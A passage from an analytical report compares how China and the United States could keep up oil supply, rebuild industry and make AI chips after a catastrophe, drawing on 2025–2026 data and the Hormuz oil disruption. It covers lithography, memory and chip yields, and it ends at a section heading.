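China has stockpiled crude oil to prepare for a blockade. EIA's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) estimates that China had nearly 1.4 billion barrels in December 2025, including about 360 million held by the government. The United States had 413 million barrels in its strategic reserve and 411 million in commercial storage. EconoTimes' *China's Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day* (2026) cites EIA estimates that China's stocks were still about 1.49 billion barrels in the second quarter of 2026.

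How long China's oil stocks would last without imports depends on rationing. At the spring 2026 refining rate of 12.8 million barrels a day, China would be short by 8.5 million barrels a day and would empty its tanks in about six months. If it cut refining to half the spring 2025 rate, the stocks would last about 17 months. After that, domestic wells alone could supply about 30% of the spring 2025 rate. In the pandemic or harvest case, pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan might keep running and make the stocks last longer.

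Coal replaces some of the missing oil and gas. Chinese plants heat coal with steam and oxygen to make a gas, then turn the gas into methanol, plastics and ammonia for fertilizer. Most of China's ammonia comes from coal, which limits the harm that losing gas imports would do to its farms. But coal is a poor substitute for oil in transport. China's plants for making liquid fuel from coal can produce only about 200,000 barrels a day, less than 2% of what its refineries process.

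Electric vehicles help more. About half of the new cars sold in China are electric or plug-in hybrids, electric heavy trucks are spreading quickly, and about three-quarters of the railway network is electrified. American freight trains nearly all burn diesel. China could therefore move more goods in an oil shortage if its grid worked. In a blackout the United States would have the advantage, because its trucks and locomotives could keep running on whatever diesel was in their tanks.

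### The 2026 oil disruption as a test

The war that began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli attacks on Iran tested the oil supplies of both the United States and China. Oil flows through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf, fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million in March, April and May, according to *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), a commentary from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The European benchmark price reached a record $144 a barrel in April. A June agreement brought some relief but broke down within weeks, and in August the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) reported that 8.3 million barrels a day of Gulf production was still shut in. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels, according to an IEA figure cited in Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil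 Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). That equals about four weeks of world consumption.

China cut its net crude imports by 3.5 million barrels a day, or 30%, in the second quarter from a year earlier, apparently with no meaningful fall in economic activity. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China is managing lower oil imports* attributes 54% of the cut to storage. China stopped adding 1.57 million barrels a day to its tanks and began withdrawing 363,000 a day. Refineries accounted for the rest by processing 1.6 million barrels a day less. The government restricted fuel exports, which fell by about 60%, and drivers used less fuel as prices rose.

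This is good evidence that China can absorb a partial loss of imports for several months. It is weaker evidence about a complete loss, because nearly half of the cut came from no longer adding to stocks, which a country can do only once. China could also still buy from other suppliers, and its imports had recovered to 9.88 million barrels a day by October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026).

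China's price controls also discouraged refining, the kind of side effect Hirshleifer warned about. Planners capped fuel prices below the level their own formula called for, so refiners could not recover the full cost of crude. In June, refining was 18% lower than a year earlier. A longer shortage under the same caps could have left filling stations without fuel while crude was still in storage.

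The United States had plenty of oil but still paid world prices for it. Its exports of crude and fuels reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, according to the IEA. The EIA reports that US refineries processed more crude than in any second quarter since 2019, when they had 4% more capacity, and that commercial crude stocks fell to their lowest level for the season since 2014. If a catastrophe ended trade, much of the exported fuel would stay in the country, but refineries would still be short of spare capacity.

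The US government's attempt to expand refining capacity was slow and small. President Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defense in April. In October, the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Defense Production Act money for refineries, but the department had not yet selected the projects. The department expected an extra "millions of gallons per day" but gave no exact figure or schedule, as IANS's *US plans $150 million boost for refinery capacity* (2026) points out. One candidate is a refinery in Tyler, Texas, which can process 74,000 barrels a day, or about 3.1 million gallons, according to Enerdata's *The US administration plans to expand 74 kb/d Delek refinery in Texas* (2026). Doubling that would add only 0.4% to national refining capacity.

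The refinery money was part of a $1 billion fund for energy projects. Other awards include up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power stations and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Roll Call reports that officials announced several of the projects in areas where Republicans faced competitive elections. An administration facing a true emergency might choose projects differently and move much faster. In March, the United States and the other IEA members agreed in less than two weeks to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks. China restricted fuel exports early in the crisis. Both governments could redirect existing oil quickly, but neither showed that it could add much refining capacity within a year.

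## Factories, materials and construction

Industrial depth is the number of production stages a country can carry out itself, from mining ore to testing the finished machine. A country with no foreign suppliers has to make a missing part, take one from another machine or go without. A country can have factories in an industrial category without being able to make everything in it. Chinese officials often say that China is the only country with factories in every category the United Nations recognizes, but CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, a survey by a Washington research institute, notes that China's first modern airliner, the C919, still relies heavily on parts from the United States and elsewhere.

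### How much each country makes

China accounted for 29% of world manufacturing in 2023 and the United States for about 17%, according to UN data in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*. These shares measure value added, which is what factories earn beyond the cost of their materials. Baldwin's *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* finds that China's share fell by almost one percentage point after the pandemic, while the American share rose slightly.

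China's lead is much larger in physical goods. The table draws on worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) for steel, Hatfield's *Cement* (2026) for cement, and VDW's *German machine tool industry leveling off* (2025) for machine tools, which cut and shape metal into parts for other machines. China's chemical share comes from Cefic's *2025 Facts and Figures* (2025) and the American share from Statista's *Share of chemical sales value worldwide in 2021* (2023). The shipping figure comes from a Chinese ministry, as reported in India Seatrade News' *China Holds 66.8 % of Global Orderbook as Shipping Demand Soars* (2026). The last column shows how much of its output China could lose and still match an undamaged United States.

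| | China | United States | Loss that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2023 | 29% of world | about 17% | about 41% |
| Crude steel, 2025 | 961 million tonnes (52%) | 82 million tonnes (4%) | 91% |
| Cement, 2025 | 1,700 million tonnes (45%) | 84 million tonnes (2%) | 95% |
| Machine tools, by value, 2025 | 37% | 9% | about 76% |
| Chemicals, by sales | 46% | about 11% (2021) | about 75% |
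| Printed circuit boards | over 50% | about 4% | over 90% |
| New merchant ships, by tonnage, 2025 | 56% | well under 1% | over 98% |

China's lead in chemicals has probably widened since 2021. BASF, the German chemical company, reports that output grew in 2025 by about 7% in China and 1.3% in the United States.

The physical volume of production is probably a better guide to rebuilding capacity than value added, because a bridge needs the same amount of steel whatever the steel costs. The OECD (2026) shows that sheet steel is much more expensive in the United States than in most other places, so a tonne made there counts for more in dollar statistics. Value added also includes profits on patented drugs and famous brands, which would do little to help rebuilding.

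China also has four times as many people to rebuild for as the United States. Per person, it still produces about five times as much cement and three times as much steel, but less than half as much manufacturing value.

Neither country is likely to run out of steel for data centers. American mills make about 220,000 tonnes a day, and a large data center might need a few tens of thousands of tonnes. China's larger steel output would matter more for rebuilding railways, ports, power stations and the many suppliers chip-making depends on.

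Dollar value is more informative for goods that are hard to make and needed in small numbers. In 2025 Boeing delivered about 600 airliners, while China's COMAC delivered about 15 of its C919 airliners. The United States is also stronger in scientific instruments, specialty materials and engineering software. Software is the easiest of these to keep after a catastrophe, because engineers can go on using the copies they have. Some programs stop working when they can't reach the seller's license server, but after a war most engineers would be willing to bypass the check.

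Machine tools fall between these groups. China's 2025 figures imply that it imported about 15% of the machine tools it bought (€3.8 billion of €25.2 billion). The United States bought €11.1 billion and made roughly €7.3 billion, so imports covered at least a third of its purchases. *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), from the German machine tool builders' association VDW, says that the United States has few domestic suppliers of high-quality equipment and describes Chinese exports as "good-enough" machines. Such machines would be adequate for pump housings and truck axles, but not for the most precise parts. German companies also make about €1 billion of machine tools a year inside China, and those factories would still be there if trade stopped.

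China is also automating faster. It installed 295,000 factory robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to IFR, the robot makers' federation. American factories still have more robots per worker, which would help a little in the pandemic case if technicians could still come in to maintain the robots.

### Rebuilding a pumping station

A country can have high national totals and still lack a part it needs. Suppose a city has lost a data center's cooling system and the pumping station that supplies its homes. The table shows roughly where each country would get the replacement parts. It omits the transformer, which could take the longest to obtain in the United States.

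| Part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete and steel bars | Makes most; imports a fifth of its cement | Makes them, mostly from imported iron ore |
| Pipes and valves | Makes iron pipe; imports many valves | Makes both |
| Large pumps | Makes them, with some imported castings and bearings | Makes them, with some imported bearings and seals |
| Electric motors | Makes some; imports many from Mexico and China | Makes them |
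| Variable-speed drives, which control the motors | Assembles them from largely Asian components | Makes them, with some imported power chips |
| Sensors and controllers | Makes many, using largely Asian circuit boards | Makes ordinary ones; imports some precise ones |

American builders could overcome the cement shortage. According to Hatfield, US kilns made 69 million tonnes of clinker, the half-finished form of cement, in 2025 and had capacity for 100 million. The unused capacity of 31 million tonnes exceeds the 23 million tonnes of cement the country imports, though some of the idle kilns would need repairs first.

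The electronics would be harder. If no drive were available, an electrician could connect the motor directly to the power supply and control the flow with valves. This wastes energy, and a large motor started this way briefly draws about six times its normal current, which a partly restored grid might not supply. Crews could also take drives from closed factories. Many repairs in the United States would probably depend on such salvage for the first year or two, while China could manufacture more of the parts.

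A subcontractor that makes parts can develop into a manufacturer of complete machines, as one company in Guiyang, in southwest China, did. It began in Shanghai in 2009, making parts for foreign companies' blowers, the machines that force air through sewage during treatment. Guiyang Daily (2026) reports that the company launched its own complete blowers in May 2026 after four years of development, and that its automated lines make more than 500 core parts a day. This is weak evidence of quality, because the newspaper is a local official outlet and the first orders were preliminary. But a company that already makes the difficult parts is much closer to producing complete machines than one that only buys them.

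A data center's own cooling plant needs much the same equipment, plus compressors and refrigerant, which both countries make.

### What each country would miss

In 2023, China produced 74 of the 77 minerals on the US Geological Survey's list and was the largest producer of 39, according to the agency's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries*. The best-known American dependency is on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes over 90% of the magnets. MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes magnets in Texas, but its expansion to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year will take until about 2028.

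This dependency would do less harm in a recovery than in peacetime. Most pumps and fans use induction motors, which contain no magnets, and crews could salvage magnets from millions of scrapped cars. The United States also has plenty of copper, the metal that ordinary motors need most. It is the sixth-largest producer of both mined and refined copper, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026).

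Medicines are a more serious worry, especially in a pandemic. India makes much of the generic medicine that Americans take, and about 70% of the drug ingredients India imports come from China. The last American plant that made penicillin's basic ingredient closed in 2004. A country with a large chemical industry could restart production, but fermentation tanks and purification equipment take time to build, and patients with infections would need treatment before then.

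China's largest material dependency is iron ore. It imported 1,238 million tonnes in 2024, about 82% of what it used. Chinese mines produced 300 million tonnes, which would make about 170 million tonnes of iron at the current ratio of iron to ore. Electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, made another 100 million tonnes of steel. Without imported ore, China could still make roughly 270 million tonnes of steel a year, more than three times current American output.

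American steelmakers need little from abroad. The United States mines more iron ore than it uses, and 71% of its steel comes from electric furnaces. It exports more than twice as much scrap as it imports, and ruined cities would contain much more. But the furnaces need reliable power, so steelmaking would have to wait until the grid was restored.

China also imports precision bearings, aircraft engines, some advanced materials, and most of its ethane, a natural gas component that some of its plastics plants use. Almost all of the imported ethane comes from the United States.

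Recent export restrictions show how fast such shortages can stop a factory. On April 4, 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. In October China blocked exports from a plant in Guangdong that packages simple, very cheap chips for Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. Within four weeks, Honda was short of chips and had cut production in North America.

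American restrictions took longer to have an effect. From late May to early July 2025, the US government withheld ethane, chip-design software and jet-engine technology from China. Chinese plastics plants had some stocks and could use other raw materials. The engine restrictions contributed to COMAC cutting its 2025 delivery target from 75 airliners to 25, and it missed the lower target too. A country trying to restore its water supply needs motors and circuit boards much more than airliner parts.

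Both governments relaxed these measures after talks, so neither country learned what a year without the other would be like. A catastrophe would also affect suppliers outside either country's control. VDW reports that the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of aluminum, sulfur and helium as well as oil.

### Factories in the mountains

China has moved industry inland before to survive a war. In the 1950s it built an industrial system that *Why China Succeeds* (Xia, 2026) calls relatively comprehensive, based on 156 projects with Soviet help. Many of these were in the northeast, close to the Soviet border. After the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in 1964, and as relations with Moscow worsened, Mao Zedong ordered a new industrial base in the interior. This program, the Third Front, lasted until 1980. Planners scattered factories near mountains and hid some in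 caves. They also built steelworks, power stations and railways so that China could keep fighting from the interior if the coast fell.

The Third Front cost about 205 billion yuan, or about 40% of the state's spending on new industry and infrastructure over the period. Much of this spending was wasteful. A truck factory in Shiyan, Hubei province, had its workshops spread along some 30 kilometers of valleys, so workers had to haul parts between them. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was 10% to 15% lower than it would have been without the program. In the 1980s the government began to move or close the plants in the worst locations.

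The program also built a great deal that is still in use. Panzhihua, in the mountains of Sichuan, makes steel, Shiyan makes trucks, and the Chengdu-Kunming railway carries freight. Four steel companies based in the interior (Hunan, Baotou, Shaanxi and Jiuquan) made 56 million tonnes in 2025, according to worldsteel. That is more than two-thirds of American output, though not all of it comes from Third Front plants.

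China's industry is much less dispersed today. CSIS describes how the country's leaders favored the coast from the late 1970s, and Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang are now centers of manufacturing. Some inland provinces have been catching up as coastal wages rise. Chongqing makes tens of millions of laptops a year, but assembles many of them from chips and other parts that come from the coast or abroad. The old inland factories tried to be self-sufficient, which made them inefficient but would be an advantage if the coast were gone.

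Distance from the coast offers less protection than it did in 1964, because satellites can find inland factories and modern missiles can reach them. Some would be priority targets, such as those in Mianyang, a Third Front city in Sichuan where China designs its nuclear weapons.

The United States never had a program on this scale, but much of its industry is spread out anyway because of the country's size and history. Hatfield counts 97 cement plants in 34 states and Puerto Rico, and electric steel furnaces operate in many regions because scrap is available almost everywhere. Petrochemicals are the main exception, with most of the plants on the Gulf Coast near the refineries.

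### Construction crews

China has perhaps 50 million construction workers and the United States about 8 million. Guizhou, a poor inland province, has more than 30,000 bridges, according to China National Radio. They include the Huajiang Grand Canyon Bridge, the world's highest, which stands about 625 meters above a river. Smithsonian magazine's *The Highest Bridge in the World Just Opened in China* (2025) reports that the bridge took more than three years to build.

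American construction is slow in normal times. A ship destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge in March 2024, and its replacement should open in 2030. But after a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007, contractors who were offered bonuses for finishing early opened a new one in under 14 months. Much of the usual delay comes from permits, design and lawsuits, which a government could cut short in an emergency, but the shortage of workers would be harder to fix.

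China is preparing some of its civilian builders to repair runways in wartime. The Star's *China enlists builders of world's highest bridge to repair runways in wartime* (2026) reported this in November, citing analysts who say that peacetime training prepares skilled civilians to fill gaps. Chinese forces often include local militia in runway repair training, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center. China Military Online's *Intelligent Equipment in Engineering Support Training* (2026) shows army engineers using unmanned excavators and loaders to clear unexploded bombs and repair damaged roads. American airmen also practice runway repair. Orozco (2026), in *379th ECES trains to restore runways during RADR exercise*, describes a drill that January by an engineer squadron in the Middle East.

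Crews that can fill a crater in a runway can also reopen a road to a power station. But while the fighting continued, the armed forces would get these crews first, and civilian repairs might have to wait. Restoring a data center or a chip factory also takes electricians, pipefitters and control engineers, whom neither army could quickly train in large numbers.

### Could China use its capacity?

In a dense supply network, a factory with 50 suppliers within a day's drive can easily replace one of them, but it may lose all 50 at once if the region loses power or a port. In April 2022, lockdowns in Shanghai and the northeastern province of Jilin cut China's vehicle production by 46% from a year earlier, but by June production was higher than a year before. This quick rebound is some evidence that production could recover after a pandemic, which would also leave the machines intact. It is little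 guide to recovery from a war that destroyed the Yangtze delta, because there would be no intact factories to reopen.

Much of China's capacity also serves foreign customers who would disappear. It exported 29% of its machine tools by value in 2025, and most of its new ships go to foreign owners. Workers would lose their wages, but the machines would remain, and a lathe that made parts for export could make parts for local pumps. Specialized plants would be harder to convert. A factory that molds plastic toys could switch to buckets and pipe fittings, but not to bearings.

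Steel is one example of China's spare industrial capacity. Chinese steel use fell from 954 million tonnes in 2021 to 796 million in 2025, and the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* attributes the latest drop to the property slump. The fall of 158 million tonnes is nearly twice what the United States uses in a year. China now exports some of the steel it no longer uses, and some of its furnaces stand idle. If mills close permanently before any catastrophe and their workers find other jobs, China will have less spare capacity for recovery.

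## Making AI chips without imports

Neither the United States nor China can make a modern AI chip without imports. The United States doesn't make its own lithography machines and makes almost no high-bandwidth memory. China lacks the best lithography machines and some of the chemicals it needs, and most of the large chips it makes don't work.

Chipmakers name each generation of process in nanometers (nm), though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC, the world leader, makes 2 nm chips in volume. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, has reached a process close to 5 nm. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts the gap at about five years.

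| Step | United States | China | Main suppliers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Leads the world | Good for older processes | Germany |
| Silicon wafers | Some production | Growing production | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
| EUV lithography | Light sources and other parts | A prototype that has made no chips | Netherlands, Germany |
| Advanced DUV lithography | Light sources and other parts | A few machines on trial, with imported parts | Netherlands, Germany, Japan |
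| Etching and deposition | Leads the world | Strong and improving | Japan, Netherlands |
| Inspection | Leads the world | Weaker | Japan |
| Photoresist | Some production | Very little of the advanced kind | Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Almost none yet | Older types in small amounts | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Packaging | Intel's plants | Strong | Taiwan |

### Design software and wafers

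Engineers use specialized software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany dominate the market. Chinese programs can do only part of the work of designing advanced chips, but China's copies of the foreign programs would keep working. Huawei's chip-design arm probably has the source code of one foreign program, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay on the Chinese chip industry in the journal American Affairs. The essay argues that American export controls have backfired, so it may overstate Chinese progress.

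Software should matter little at first, because either country would presumably restart production of a chip it had already made, using the existing design and masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern).

Companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea supply most of the world's large silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company GlobalWafers opened a plant in Sherman, Texas, in 2025, and several Chinese companies make wafers good enough for memory and older chips. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and most of the very pure quartz for these crucibles comes from one small town in North Carolina. Wafers are easy to stockpile, because a fab can clean old ones before using them.

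### Lithography

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive liquid. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which can print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls stop it from selling them to China.

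The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can print the features of a 28 nm chip in one exposure. To make finer features, engineers print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the line, leaving the film as two narrower lines. Doing this twice turns one line into four. SMIC uses such methods to make its 7 nm chips on machines from ASML. Each extra step can introduce a defect or a slight misalignment.

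American factories make important parts of ASML's lithography machines. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego, and an ASML plant in Connecticut builds other large modules. But the lenses and mirrors come from Zeiss, and the powerful lasers inside EUV light sources come from Trumpf, both in Germany. No American company makes a complete lithography machine for advanced chips.

China has started to make its own immersion machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) gives a target of 12 by the end of 2026 for Yuliangsheng, which developed the machine. The two reports describe the production effort differently, so the higher 2026 figure may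 include machines that the lower one doesn't.

The main weakness of China's lithography machines is their reliance on imported parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says that it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. TrendForce's sources suggest that the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. If so, an isolated China could build only as many machines as it had lenses to salvage, unless its own lens makers caught up. Another Chinese manufacturer, SMEE, claims that over 90% of the key components in its machines for printing wafers are domestic (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026), but an isolated China would still need a source for the rest, because the machines don't work without them.

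Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares China's five machines with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers in a typical year. A recovering country would need far fewer than 130, though the gap matters commercially. If each Chinese machine handled 175 wafers an hour, roughly the speed of the 2008 ASML model to which the Financial Times compared the Chinese design, and ran 60% of the time, it would make about 76,000 exposures a month. If a 7 nm chip takes 40 immersion exposures, that is enough for 1,900 finished wafers a month, and 12 machines could support about 23,000. No one has published the Chinese machine's actual speed or accuracy, and chipmakers are still testing it on simpler chips.

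In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as embarrassing for that forecast. The forecast may still be right, because a handful of machines for testing is not commercial scale.

China's EUV project is much further from producing chips. A prototype completed in Shenzhen in early 2025 generates EUV light but had not printed a wafer by mid-2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. China would also need nearly perfect mirrors, suitable photoresist and equipment for making EUV masks. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes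 in 2007 and 2008, but TSMC did not use EUV in mass production until 2018.

*Innovation under Pressure* describes a best case in which China makes small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027, but it lists so many missing pieces that 2030 looks early. Huawei plans to make 1.4 nm chips by 2031 without EUV, partly by rearranging the circuits to move data faster. A catastrophe in the next few years would probably interrupt both projects before either could help.

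### Etching, deposition and inspection

Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch the pattern into them and look for defects. The United States is strongest in this equipment. Of the six main equipment suppliers TSMC lists for its Arizona site, three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), two are Dutch (ASML and ASM) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). But American companies build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, so without trade they would have to expand factories in Texas, California and Oregon.

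The lack of a Japanese machine could stop an American fab as surely as the lack of a Dutch lithography machine. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that spread photoresist on wafers and develop it after exposure, and no American company makes an equivalent for advanced fabs.

China has made its fastest progress in etching and deposition. Domestic suppliers won over 40% of Chinese fabs' purchases in those categories in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 25% in measurement and inspection and 18% in lithography. Their overall share rose from about 10% to 35% in three years. These figures cover only new purchases, and most of the machines already in Chinese fabs are foreign. In March, leaders of several Chinese chip companies, who were asking for more state coordination, described their own equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak."

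This strength partly makes up for the weakness in lithography, because repeated patterning uses more etching and deposition in place of shorter-wavelength light, but it still requires a lithography machine.

### Photoresist and gases

Japanese companies make most of the advanced grades of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid on the wafer. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the grade used in immersion machines, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). The United States has some production in Massachusetts and Oregon, and Lam Research sells a method that deposits resist as a dry film instead of a liquid.

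Photoresist is hard to stockpile because it usually expires within 6 to 12 months, even in cold storage. A fab could try expired resist, but would probably lose more chips to defects.

The two countries are more evenly matched on gases. The United States is one of the largest producers of helium, which fabs use for cooling, while China imports most of its helium. China is a major producer of neon, which is used in the lasers of DUV machines. Ukraine purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices rose steeply when that supply stopped, but fabs kept running on stocks, recycled gas and new suppliers. A gas shortage should be easier to survive than a shortage of photoresist.

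### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is the largest gap in American production. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of the world's supply, but Micron makes its share in Taiwan and Japan. Micron's fab in Virginia makes older types of memory, and its new fab in Boise, Idaho, should produce its first wafers in mid-2027.

China's main producer of working memory chips is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Largely because of CXMT, China's share of the world market for these chips grew from 0.6% to 5% in four years, according to *Semiconductors* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. *Innovation under Pressure* expects most of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory to be two or more generations old, with a small amount of a newer type. The company planned to open a plant in Shanghai by late 2026 to stack the chips. Huawei has meanwhile been using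 up South Korean memory it bought before export controls tightened.

AI chips can work without high-bandwidth memory, but the alternatives need far more hardware. One recent stack of this memory delivers about a terabyte of data per second, as much as 40 of the memory modules common in older servers. The American company Groq did without it in its first AI chip by keeping all data on the processor. GlobalFoundries makes that chip in New York State on a 14 nm process that needs no EUV. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so holding the three terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 13,000 of them.

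Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips in Taiwan. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports that the company began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. Until then, the United States could turn to Intel, which has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies* says that the company can package chips from any manufacturer. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in November Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to Intel's main packaging method.

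MERICS counts China among the world leaders in chip packaging. China and the United States both still depend on Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that makes nearly all the insulating film in the boards beneath advanced processors.

### The fabs in late 2026

The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) for TSMC, TechSpot for Intel, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* for Samsung.

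| American site | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, second fab | 3 nm | Volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, third fab | 2 nm and finer | Due by the end of the decade |
| Intel, Phoenix and Hillsboro, Oregon | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | About 30,000 wafers a month |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Trial production due by the end of 2026, mass production in 2027; goal of 50,000 wafers a month |

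The United States can already make processors for leading AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in Phoenix. The same fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, though most of those are much smaller. Intel's newest process mainly serves its own products, but the company signed its first outside customer in November (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Samsung's first product in Taylor, Texas, will be a self-driving chip for Tesla (Electrek, 2026, *Samsung's Texas fab enters production for Tesla's AI5 chip on 2nm*).

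Construction at these sites, in peacetime and with every supplier working, also shows how long a country would wait to replace a destroyed fab. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and reached volume production more than four years later. It finished the building for the second in 2025 and planned to start moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Preparing the production lines can then take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025).

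SMIC makes its advanced chips in two fabs in Shanghai. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that these fabs have enough ASML machines for about 70,000 wafers a month, and that new lines at Huawei and another chipmaker could bring China's total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026. The number of wafers is therefore not China's main problem.

The chip industries of both countries are geographically concentrated. One warhead on Phoenix could end TSMC's American production and about half of Intel's most advanced output, and one on Shanghai could do similar damage to SMIC. Intel's Oregon site is a better backup for the United States than Huawei's new, unproven fabs near Shenzhen are for China.

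### Why large chips suffer most

A single defect in the wrong place can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is:

Yield ≈ e^(−area × defect density)

The area is in square centimeters, the density is in defects per square centimeter, and e is about 2.718. A phone processor covers about 1 cm². The largest AI processors cover about 8 cm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and about 60 of them fit on a wafer.

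| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (1 cm²) | AI chip (8 cm²) | Working AI chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 27 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |

TechSpot gives 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimeter as the normal range for mature processes. Tripling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the number of working phone chips by less than a fifth and the number of working AI chips by four-fifths.

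TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a teardown of a Huawei phone processor. TechInsights confirmed that SMIC had made the processor on N+3, its newest process, without EUV. It judged N+3 good enough for phones but not viable for data center AI chips, because the yield would be too low.

SMIC's older 7 nm process seems to have a similar problem. *Innovation under Pressure* cites reports that fewer than ten of the about 60 Ascend chips on each SMIC wafer work. By the formula, one to nine working chips per wafer means a defect density of roughly 0.24 to 0.5. At that density, 60% to 79% of phone chips made on the same line would work, so Huawei can sell millions of phones while struggling to make AI chips.

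The same essay puts the upper limit at three million Chinese AI chips a year, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30 working chips each. That is only about 12% of SMIC's annual capacity at 70,000 wafers a month, but getting 30 working chips per wafer would require a defect density below 0.1. At five per wafer, the same wafers would yield 500,000 chips. Huawei was reportedly aiming for as many as 1.6 million Ascend processors in 2026, some of them from stock. Making them all at five per wafer would take 320,000 wafers, or nearly two-fifths of SMIC's capacity, and leave much less for phones.

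The American figures are also uncertain. TechSpot suggests that Intel's 18A process has a defect density near 0.1 defects per cm², while Shilov reports a yield of 70%, which would imply a density of about 0.3 for a chip the size of Intel's laptop processors (about 1.1 cm²). Both could be right if the 70% refers to a larger chip or excludes chips that work but run too slowly. TSMC's 4 nm process in Phoenix is a safer choice for large AI chips because it is older and better tested.

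Designers can reduce the losses from defects by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, so real yields are often higher than the formula predicts. They can also divide one large processor into several small pieces. At 0.3 defects per cm², a 2 cm² piece has a yield of 55%, so a manufacturer that tested the pieces and joined four good ones would get about six times as many complete processors from a wafer as it would by making each processor as a single chip. This would suit China, which is good at packaging, but data moves more slowly between joined pieces than within a single chip, and moving it uses more power.

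### How long a fab would run once cut off

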